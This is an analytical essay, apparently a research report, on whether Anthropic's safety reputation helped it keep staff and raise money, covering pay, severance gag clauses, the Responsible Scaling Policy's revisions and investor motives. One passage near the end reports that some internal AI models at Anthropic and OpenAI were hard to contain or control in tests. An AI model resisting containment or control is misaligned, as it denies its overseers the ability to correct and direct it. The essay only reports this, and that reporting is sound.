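A bigger worry is that another count shows no such gap. In August 2025, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all adding engineers two to three times as fast as they were losing them. Zeki counted a different set of jobs, but that hardly seems enough to explain why its figure was 22 rather than 2 or 3. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to judge because both companies were so young and small.

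The old retention rates also date from when Anthropic was much smaller. It now has over 5,000 employees, and the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that half of them had been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He based this on the company's age and growth, without internal data. If he is even roughly right, we can infer little about why today's staff will stay or leave from the 80% retention rate among the small, safety-minded groups of 2021 and 2022.

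### Pay, contracts and research freedom

Anthropic's employees don't have to accept low pay to work on its mission. By November 2026, they cost the company an average of more than $100,000 each per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026).

Money cannot be the whole explanation for Anthropic's retention, because OpenAI also paid extremely well. Some of its top researchers earned more than $10 million a year. It reportedly offered bonuses of over $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more to stop people leaving for SSI (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). OpenAI's shares were also rising steeply, yet it kept only 67% of its recruits for two years.

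A safety identity is one possible reason for the difference. Another is the failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in November 2023, when many of the people in SignalFire's sample were in their first two years. OpenAI's staff could also easily raise money for their own companies. Mira Murati took 20 people from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab before announcing the company.

The main difficulty with crediting Anthropic's retention to its safety identity is that DeepMind kept almost the same share of its recruits without presenting itself as a refuge from reckless competitors. DeepMind's contracts may have helped. It reportedly barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months after they stopped work, while continuing to pay them. Researchers who had resigned but were still being paid could easily appear on LinkedIn as current employees, which would raise DeepMind's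 retention rate. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, does not enforce most such agreements. Without these agreements, DeepMind might have fallen further behind Anthropic, but nobody has published how many people they covered.

DeepMind's later decline is more informative, because its staff said what had changed. Google had reorganised the lab around improving and selling Gemini and made some papers harder to publish. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The commentator White quotes similarly described OpenAI as a research lab at war with itself after ChatGPT made it a consumer company. Anthropic may have gained from both changes simply by being a good place to do research.

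Of the researchers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta has no comparable safety identity, yet it attracted almost as many as Anthropic.

Researchers also follow one another. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with Jumper, joined Anthropic soon after he did. Some researchers may also want influence over what a lab does. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) described a small group of top scientists at OpenAI and other leading labs who were challenging executives and shaping company policy. Someone worried about AI might join a lab for that influence, whatever the lab's reputation.

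### Alignment researchers and other staff

Neither SignalFire nor Zeki separated alignment researchers from other staff. This is a serious gap because a safety identity should matter most to people who have made safety their career. They are a small part of a company of 5,000, so a company-wide average could hide a very strong effect on them.

Leike and many of the early employees said they joined Anthropic because of safety. But Cat Wu, who ran the product side of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, left for OpenAI in November 2026. She was the third important person to leave Claude Code in two weeks, according to *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Anthropic was only weeks from a stock-market listing, but neither its mission nor its shares were enough to keep the three from leaving.

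The people most attracted to a company by its safety identity may also be the quickest to turn against it if it disappoints them. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026 and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler now helps run an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, and his acquaintances are not a random sample. But if their view is common among alignment researchers, Anthropic's reputation may now appeal most to people who know less about alignment.

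### How to measure the effect

The most useful data would be a record of the offers people rejected. For each person with offers from both Anthropic and a rival, it would need to include each offer's salary, the value of the shares at the time, the kind of work and the computing power available. Researchers could then estimate how much more the rival had to pay before half the candidates chose it. That sum would be the value of everything candidates liked about Anthropic apart from pay, including its models and their future colleagues.

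Comparing alignment researchers with other engineers could help estimate how much of Anthropic's appeal is due to safety. Suppose a rival had to pay engineers an extra $200,000 a year to choose it over Anthropic, and alignment researchers an extra $700,000. Both groups would get the same shares and work with the same models at Anthropic, so the $500,000 difference would be a first estimate of what the safety identity was worth to the alignment researchers. That estimate would be too high if they also preferred Anthropic for its larger or better alignment team. Training programmes for new safety researchers, such as MATS, could help by recording which offers their graduates turned down as well as where they went.

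Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei asks new hires to tell the rivals they rejected why they chose Anthropic, hoping the rivals will get "really sick of it". These explanations would be more useful if they included the pay each company offered, since new hires are likely to cite Anthropic's mission when their employer has asked them to praise it.

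Anthropic's listing makes another test possible. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked whether newly rich staff would leave, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Kedrosky pointed out that early recruits got their shares at much lower prices than later ones. Two engineers who do the same job and joined a few months apart may therefore believe equally in the mission but have very different amounts of money at stake. If the one with more shares still to earn is much more likely to stay, the shares explain much of why people stay. If both stay equally long, the explanation must be something they have in common, which could be the mission, the research, the models or the people they work with.

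## How closely do recruits check a company's safety claims?

Researchers who join an AI lab often know enough to spot a weak safety claim, but how much they can find out depends on when they look.

Before accepting an offer, a candidate can compare versions of a lab's policies, read its research and its critics, and question friends who work there. Most other useful information stays inside the company, including drafts of new policies, test results for unreleased models, and each team's share of computing power. Employees learn some of it, such as the conditions attached to severance pay, only when they leave.

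Candidates depend on what employees tell them, and employees may be passing on what their leaders told them. Anthropic staff have described meetings and online discussions in which Dario Amodei answered hard questions convincingly. A critic replied that the staff's confidence is weak evidence if Amodei is good at reassuring clever people.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is an unusually full account of how one recruit made up his mind. Carlsmith had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and came to lead its team studying how dangerous advanced AI might be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave.

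One recruit who joined Anthropic did not think the company was safe. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought Anthropic might well play an important part in such a disaster. He also believed that no company had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. He joined because he thought, without being sure, that he could help most there.

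Carlsmith weighed several possible harms. Anthropic may speed up a dangerous race by competing at the frontier. It has hired so many safety researchers that governments, non-profits and other labs may not have enough, and those it has hired may start to think alike. Working there could also limit what he said in public, change what he believed, or lead other people to trust the company more than he did.

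He thought Anthropic's part in the race probably does more good than harm, because a frontier lab can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and set an example for its rivals. The industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he admitted that this comparison could mislead, since Anthropic's staff would all be doing something else.

He then added that this judgement did not settle the matter, because his own work at Anthropic might still do good even if the company were harmful overall. That position is reasonable, but someone who might take the job either way has less reason to check whether the company's claims are true.

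Carlsmith, who had investigated AI risk for a living, went through the main accusations against Anthropic in a long footnote. He had seen some evidence that early investors thought the company had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. He would trust it less if it had made and broken such a promise, but the sacrifices it had made to hold back persuaded him that its reluctance had been genuine. He had not looked closely at the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. He could not judge from outside whether the company suffered from groupthink and overconfidence, so he planned to assess this after joining.

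He was more careful to protect his freedom to speak. Before he accepted the job, he and Anthropic agreed that the company would have to approve anything he published about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If this arrangement failed in practice, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith also planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to resign or to see his shares lose value. A reader asked why someone helping to decide how Claude should behave would take shares at all. Carlsmith answered that the conflict of interest was real, but the sum was too large to turn down casually. He said he could give much of it away, and that he cared about his own security and his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

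### Mikhail Samin's case against Anthropic

Later that month, Mikhail Samin published a much harsher assessment, the forum post on staff values mentioned at the start. Samin argued that Anthropic's leaders are untrustworthy and that its employees should stop giving them the benefit of the doubt.

He accused them of giving the impression that they would not push the frontier and then pushing it, and of dropping commitments from the Responsible Scaling Policy without announcing it. He also objected to how they handled SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety. By his count, lawmakers made five of the nine changes Anthropic requested in full and three in part, but the company still did not formally support the bill.

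Samin thought the direction of these changes showed that the leaders were dishonest. If they were simply learning as they went, some changes should have made the company more cautious, but he saw them all making it more like an ordinary competitor. This is a good argument but not a conclusive one, because pressure from rivals could also push honest leaders in one direction.

Samin did not expect the company's unusual structure to stop its leaders. He found little sign that Reed Hastings, a director appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, cared about catastrophic risks from AI. He also feared that an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent the directors the trustees appoint from dismissing the chief executive. He asked staff to press for stronger governance or to consider giving up work that makes the models more capable, and suggested they write down in advance what evidence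 would make them leave.

Anyone can check what he wrote about the published policies and letters. Other parts, including much of his account of private lobbying, rely on sources he did not name.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that working there was a great way to contribute to AI safety, even in roles outside alignment research. Hatfield-Dodds also said that private information contradicted Samin's argument and that some of Samin's sources had lied about Anthropic before. That may be true, but outsiders could not check it, and one reader complained that such replies amounted to asking people to defer to the writer's judgement.

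Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher with about two-thirds of his wealth in OpenAI shares, criticised Samin's method. Ngo found it hard to tell Samin's evidence from his inferences. He also thought the word "untrustworthy" meant little unless Samin said whether he was comparing Anthropic with other labs, companies in general or some ideal.

Another defender thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's leaders were deliberately deceiving their staff, because so many of them had left OpenAI in protest and would be hard to fool again. More plausibly, well-meaning leaders had biased beliefs, described events in ways that flattered themselves and made ordinary mistakes. If so, employees need to watch for lies and also for bad judgement, which is harder to spot among people who share the same assumptions.

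Samin and his critics also disagreed about whether staff can restrain the company. He wrote that Anthropic softened its opposition to SB 1047 only after employees objected. A commenter who defended Anthropic called this false and said the company had been trying to turn a bill that could not pass into one that could. In the same discussion, an AI safety researcher suggested that many of Anthropic's staff trust its leaders too much. The researcher did not entirely blame them, because learning enough to second-guess leaders on something like state legislation takes a lot of time, which most employees spend on their own jobs.

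Leaving has problems of its own. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' joke on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that such researchers found a new, safer lab, which is how both Anthropic and SSI began. A more serious reason to stay, given by Carlsmith, is that people inside a lab can push it to publish evidence of danger and to support regulation.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

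In July 2023 OpenAI announced its superalignment team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise didn't cover computing power that OpenAI secured later.

Spread evenly over four years, the 20% came to 5% of OpenAI's July 2023 compute each year. If OpenAI's compute had grown fourfold by the third year, the team's share that year would have been 1.25% of the total.

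In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power and that its allocation never came close to the promised 20%. The researchers who made those requests had known about the shortfall for months. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

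The public therefore learned of the shortfall about ten months after the promise. A candidate who applied in early 2024 could have found out sooner only if someone on the team was willing to talk. Insiders were good at checking this promise because it included a number and they were supposed to benefit from it.

### Anthropic's secret agreements

Anthropic had some departing employees sign severance agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or to reveal that they had agreed not to. These former employees therefore could not warn candidates about the restriction.

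OpenAI's exit agreements became public in May 2024. Anthropic kept quiet about its own similar agreements until July, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that he knew of them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had recently recognised that such terms conflicted with its mission, was removing them, and would not enforce the old ones. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

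Habryka called that last remark a lie, because the agreements he knew of were perfectly clear. Neel Nanda, a former employee whom Anthropic had by then released from his agreement, confirmed that the agreement had explicitly barred him from mentioning it. Carlsmith later called McCandlish's comment misleading but noted that McCandlish had since clarified it. According to Samin, at least one departing employee asked Anthropic to drop the clause, and the company refused.

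Some former Anthropic employees had signed away the right to complain about the company, so a careful candidate who contacted them before July 2024 might have mistaken their silence for a good sign. Nobody has published how many signed, which makes it hard to know how much to discount Anthropic's good reputation among former staff in those years.

### Was the Responsible Scaling Policy binding?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been public since September 2023. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026) points out that the same document allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

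Some employees talked as if only the first part mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work, told a sceptic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read the policy. Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew bind him so he could not steer towards the sirens.

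Anthropic then loosened the policy in stages. It had promised to define each safety level before its models reached the level below it. In October 2024 it dropped part of that promise without announcing the change. When a reporter noticed in May 2025 that the company was treating a new model as level 3 without having publicly defined level 4, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", according to *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

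In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the company kept all its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. GovAI's first reaction to the new version was still "rather negative".

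Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that staff could follow early discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025, and that drafts close to the final version had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. So for about a year, candidates were reading a promise that employees had reason to think might soon be dropped.

Thomas wrote that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about safety, although he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He also considered the policy's new version an improvement. Hubinger maintained that he had only described what the 2023 text required and had never claimed it would stay the same.

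Outsiders had doubted from the start that the policy would ever stop Anthropic. Habryka and Hubinger set up a prediction market where people could bet on whether the commitments would force the company to pause. Traders first put the chance at about a third, and by mid-2026 at about 2%. The early odds don't prove that traders thought the promise wouldn't bind the company, since they could also have hoped that Anthropic's safeguards would keep up with its models. But the clause that allowed revisions was public, and outside sceptics gave it more weight than some experts inside the company did.

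The revision also exposed a problem with deciding in advance when to quit. As Samin recommended, Hatfield-Dodds had kept a written list of events that would lead to resignation, including a "severe or willful violation" of the Responsible Scaling Policy. After Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, another forum user asked why that did not count as a violation. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it had not technically violated it. An employee who wants a firm limit would have to write down the conduct they object to, such as training a model without adequate safeguards, rather than rely on a document the company can rewrite.

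### Resignations, dismissals and fears

Some people do leave over what they find, including Leike, Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign its exit agreement even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, and this is strong evidence that his concern was sincere.

Employees who raise concerns can also lose their jobs, though the reasons are often in dispute. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over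 AI risks* (2026).

The three rejected that account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

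Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the rules. Whoever was right, colleagues now have a reason to hesitate before sharing concerns with an outside evaluator, so less of what they find may reach future candidates.

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, some of which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

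"Many" could mean a few dozen people at companies with thousands of staff. But it is hard to argue from the report that employees simply believe what their companies tell the public. The report also describes much the same fear at both companies, so Anthropic's safety identity has not convinced all its staff that its models are safe. A candidate who joined either company that autumn could not have tested the claim beforehand, because those models were secret.

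### Why staff may know more than they act on

Employees have better access to a company than any outsider, and many are experts, but they are also the people its claims persuaded. If 100 researchers look into a lab and 30 decide to trust it and join, a survey of its recruits will include only those 30, not the 70 who looked just as hard and stayed away. To interpret staff praise for a lab's safety work, we need to know how many equally well-informed people turned the lab down, and labs don't publish that number.

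An employee's shares could keep them from resigning but have little effect on whether they argue for caution. An employee might hold $5 million in shares, of which $3 million is still unearned. If they persuaded the company to delay a model and the delay lowered the company's value by 2%, they would lose $100,000. Resigning would cost them $3 million. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's essay said, quite believably given these figures, that the value of their shares hardly crossed their mind when they argued for something that would cost the company money.

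Employees who pledge shares to charity still have a conflict of interest, because even someone who cared only about doing good would have a strong reason to want the share price to rise. According to the same discussion, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that early employees pledge, on up to half of their shares, and matches later employees one for one on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares who pledged half would therefore direct $20 million to charity. If Anthropic pays its match in shares and the price halves, the employee loses $2.5 million on the shares they kept and the charities lose $10 million.

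The employee who played down the effect of shares thought friends and colleagues were a much bigger source of bias. People at a lab spend their days with others who have made the same choice, and many live near one another and socialise together. Someone who resigns in protest is telling those friends that perhaps they should leave as well. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by publishing his views before he joined and planning to stay in touch with people who disagree with him. Most recruits have no such public record of their earlier views to compare their current ones with.

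Candidates have one advantage over employees in that they have nothing to lose yet. A candidate with several offers could ask each lab for the agreement it gives departing staff, any draft changes to its safety policy, and the share of computing power its safety teams received in the past year. A lab might refuse, but the candidate would then at least know which of its claims they would have to take on trust.

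## What part did safety play in Anthropic's fundraising?

Investors who worried about AI supplied most of Anthropic's money in its first two years but very little afterwards. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on AI risk, led the company's first large round, a $124 million Series A, in May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). Other investors included the Center for Emerging Risk Research, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy. The company had no product, and Dario Amodei said it expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

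Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million Series B in 2022. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, took part, and Tallinn invested again. Anthropic, which then had about 40 staff, said the money would help it build infrastructure for experiments on the safety of large models. According to Tallinn, FTX paid $500 million for non-voting shares. If so, FTX supplied 86% of that round and 71% of the $704 million Anthropic raised across the two rounds. FTX went bankrupt later in 2022 after misusing its customers' deposits, and its administrators sold the stake to help repay customers.

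Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these investors cared about safety. Schmidt, for example, had backed many technology companies. The $704 million is best treated as an upper limit on how much investors put into these rounds because of safety.

### How much did the early money matter?

Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so the first two rounds made up half a percent of the total:

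$0.704 billion ÷ $141 billion = 0.5%.

The stock-market listing further reduced the first two rounds' share of the money Anthropic had raised. The company received about $91.6 billion from the public offering (Anthropic, 2026), more than the $81.3 billion in early reports because the banks used their option to buy extra shares. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. With those sums included, the first two rounds supplied less than 0.3% of the total.

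These percentages understate the importance of the early rounds, because a startup has no other money when its first funding arrives. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, dates Google's first $300 million to 2022. By that dating, the Series A and B supplied about 70% of what Anthropic raised before 2023. Anthropic had also used little of the later money. Mowshowitz notes that it still had $131 billion in October 2026, so in five years it had used about $10 billion of its investors' cash. The first two rounds could have covered 7% of that $10 billion.

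Tallinn wrote in an online discussion that Anthropic's founders would have had no more trouble setting up the company without him and Moskovitz. He thought they could have raised a similar amount from venture capital firms, "perhaps even at a better valuation", but chose investors like him because they did not want a venture firm's desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy.

In Tallinn's account, the founders may have sold these early shares to safety-minded investors for less, not more, than other investors would have paid. For example, if a venture firm had valued the company at $1 billion and Tallinn's group had valued it at $800 million, the founders would have had to sell 12.4% of the company to the venture firm or 15.5% to Tallinn's group to raise $124 million. They would have given up the additional 3.1 percentage points in exchange for investors who put less pressure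 on them.

Tallinn has inside knowledge of the deal, but he also has a reason to call his money replaceable, since critics blame him for helping to start a dangerous company. SSI's first round shows that a famous researcher could raise $1 billion without a product in 2024. In May 2021, however, ChatGPT was still 18 months away and few investors had seen an AI lab make money. Amodei and his colleagues would probably have raised something from venture firms, but it is much less certain that they could have raised another $580 million a year later while still selling nothing.

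The early backers may have helped more with hiring. Tallinn thought it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. Researchers who had just left OpenAI over safety had good reason to be wary of another lab that answered to venture capitalists.

### The case against the early backers

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai did not want to signal approval of the company's plans, take part in work that seemed likely to increase the risk of catastrophe, or become biased in the company's favour.

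Tallinn accepted this as a fair criticism of his choice. He had also hesitated to invest for fear of signalling approval, and had discussed that worry at the time with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known pessimists about AI. But a world in which he had refused to invest did not seem obviously better to him.

Tallinn's general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. This is partly a hedge, because if AI advances quickly, his shares rise in value and he has more to give when safety research needs it most. The policy does good only if his donations help more than his investments hurt, and he admitted that he could not be sure which effect was larger.

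Harsher critics argue that Anthropic's founders had already sped up AI by building GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, that they sped it up again by starting a competitor, and that none of the company's safety research has made up for the lost time. A defender replied that if everyone who worried about AI stayed away from frontier labs, people who worried less would build the same systems slightly later. The disagreement is largely about how much a delay is worth. Someone who thinks alignment research needs many more years will see the early investments as a serious mistake, while someone who thinks progress depends on experiments with the newest models will mind the lost time much less.

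### What different audiences heard

In early 2023, someone deciding whether to apply for a job at Anthropic asked its staff to explain the company's plan, and set out their answers in *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*. The staff reasoned that nobody understood large AI models well enough to make them safe through theory alone, so researchers had to experiment on them, and that some important behaviour appeared only in the largest models. Each generation cost more than the last, and Anthropic did not expect philanthropists to pay for it, so the company needed investors and sales. The staff thought the plan might speed up AI somewhat, but expected the gains in safety to outweigh this. They also said the company had taken great care to give investors very little influence over its decisions.

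One reader accepted much of this but asked why Anthropic wanted to be a "top player", when it could study large models without trying to match OpenAI. The writer replied, in part, that governments listen more to leading companies. Another reader warned of "safetywashing", in which a harmful company does some good alignment research and uses its reputation for that work to attract staff and investment.

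The staff also hoped that Anthropic would draw away investors who might otherwise have funded OpenAI. This has not worked reliably. Microsoft, long one of OpenAI's main backers, took part in Anthropic's February 2026 round, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*.

Anthropic's pitch to venture investors put more emphasis on competition. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on the pitch deck for the company's Series C. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

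This is a reason to invest quickly in a race that few companies can win, and it would appeal just as much to an investor with no interest in safety. It is consistent with what the staff said, because people who fear careless rivals also want to beat them. But it is an awkward argument for a company that hoped to avoid making the race worse, since it would have given any rival who believed it a reason to speed up.

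Spark Capital, a venture firm, led the $450 million round, which Anthropic announced that May. In the announcement, Amodei spoke of "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier" and did not mention leaving competitors behind. Yasmin Razavi, the Spark partner who joined the board, praised the team's concern for safety and the popularity of its products. The venture investors did hear about safety, but they also heard a commercial case that could be made without it.

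### The disputed promise about the frontier

One writer on AI safety said Moskovitz earnestly believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer asked several employees about this at a social event, and some replied that it had never been a commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities a couple of years earlier.

Both sides could be honest, because a founder who says "we aren't trying to push the frontier" may be describing this year's plan, while an investor who is worried about AI may well hear a promise. The public evidence is mainly people's memories of private conversations, and small differences in wording would matter a great deal. Anthropic could have promised never to train a model better than its rivals', never to release one first, or merely to avoid speeding up the whole field.

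Anthropic did hold back for a time. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but used it for research instead of releasing it, and so probably gave up a large early lead with the public. Carlsmith took such sacrifices as a sign of genuine reluctance, but they do not show that the founders had promised to stay reluctant. By May 2026, chief financial officer Krishna Rao was saying that new funding would help Anthropic "stay at the research frontier".

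If Moskovitz invested because of a promise that the founders did not think they had made, Anthropic's safety identity brought in some money through a misunderstanding. That money was at most part of the $124 million Series A. The misunderstanding may have affected recruiting more than fundraising, because people in the AI safety community who believed in the promise were also recommending Anthropic to engineers.

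### What later investors said they were buying

Anthropic wrote much more about customers in its later announcements. The table compares its valuation in each round with its annualised revenue, which is roughly a recent month's sales times twelve. The figures come from Anthropic's announcements of its Series E, Series F and Series H (2026), and from The Decoder for the Series G.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
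|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion (start of 2025) | about 60 |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | over $5 billion | about 37 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | over $47 billion | about 21 |

The valuation rose about 16-fold over these rounds while revenue rose about 47-fold, so sales growth is more than enough to explain the increase. If investors had been paying a growing premium for safety, the last column should have risen, but it fell by about two-thirds. They could still have paid a steady premium, since investors normally pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows.

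Investors also put business first in their own statements, although Divesh Makan of ICONIQ, which led the Series F, said that its investment reflected "belief in their values" as well as saying that business leaders found Claude reliable. GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that led the next round with Coatue, a US investment firm, called Anthropic the "market leader in enterprise AI".

Anthropic published statements from all four lead investors in the Series H, and none of them mentioned safety. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter praised Claude's adoption by demanding customers, Marc Stad of Dragoneer praised the pace of technical progress, and Alfred Lin of Sequoia praised what Claude was learning about how businesses work. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks came closest to mentioning safety when he said that Anthropic's researchers worked with "unmatched clarity of purpose" and that its culture, mission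 and commercial momentum reinforced one another. This fits the idea that investors pay for the staff a safety identity attracts.

Press release statements are weak evidence of anyone's private motives. But these investors could easily have praised Anthropic's caution, and they evidently thought other things were more worth saying.

Amazon and Google had their own commercial reasons to invest in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion before the listing. Their combined investment was nearly 60 times what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. In return, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google over the next decade or so, more than five times what they had invested. Both companies also earn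 fees when their cloud customers buy Claude. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, which fits what the staff said about keeping investors at a distance. But a company that expects to need more money still has to consider what its investors want. A funder that can withhold $30 billion if sales disappoint has plenty of influence without a board seat.

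In March 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed six Anthropic investors and found them divided over the company's dispute with the Pentagon, in which a principle threatened sales. J.D. Russell, who runs the investment firm Alpha Funds, respected Anthropic's positions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but was disappointed to see a national security matter argued in public. Six people cannot represent all of Anthropic's investors, but if most had bought shares because the company would refuse certain work, more of the six should have welcomed the refusal.

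### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic's need for capital eventually conflicted with its stated views on who should control AI. Amodei had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI is introduced, partly to stop authoritarian governments from overpowering them. When FTX's administrators were selling its Anthropic stake in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. An Abu Dhabi state fund bought a large part of the stake, though the money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic.

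In a leaked Slack message from July 2025, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators". But he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder" without that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. The American Bazaar reported that he also told staff he wished the company were not in this position. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the decision an ethical reversal.

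Amodei was frank with his staff about the compromise, but the public announcement of the Series F that September listed the Qatar Investment Authority without comment, in alphabetical order among the other investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund, helped lead the next round in February 2026 and invested again in May.

Anthropic did not say how much the Gulf funds invested, so it is hard to judge whether the company needed their money. In July 2025 its annualised revenue was only around $5 billion, and Amodei could not have known how fast it would grow. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so in hindsight it looks as if it could have managed without the Gulf money, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

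The reasoning in the Slack message closely resembles what staff told the job applicant in 2023. The argument is that safety work needs frontier models, frontier models need money, and so the company has to take money from people it would rather avoid. This argument justified taking money from venture capitalists, then cloud companies, then Gulf states, and it has no clear stopping point. Anthropic could show that it has a limit by refusing money it badly needs. Its rejection of Saudi buyers in 2024 was a much weaker test, because FTX owned the shares and Anthropic would not have received the proceeds.

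## Did the safety label help Safe Superintelligence raise billions without a product?

Anthropic's sales can explain most of its later valuations, but SSI has never sold anything. Its investors must have been paying for something else, such as Sutskever's talent, the research, the mission or, in NVIDIA's case, a new customer.

### Three rounds of funding

Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, with Daniel Gross, a technology investor, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024), so investors knew that revenue was a long way off.

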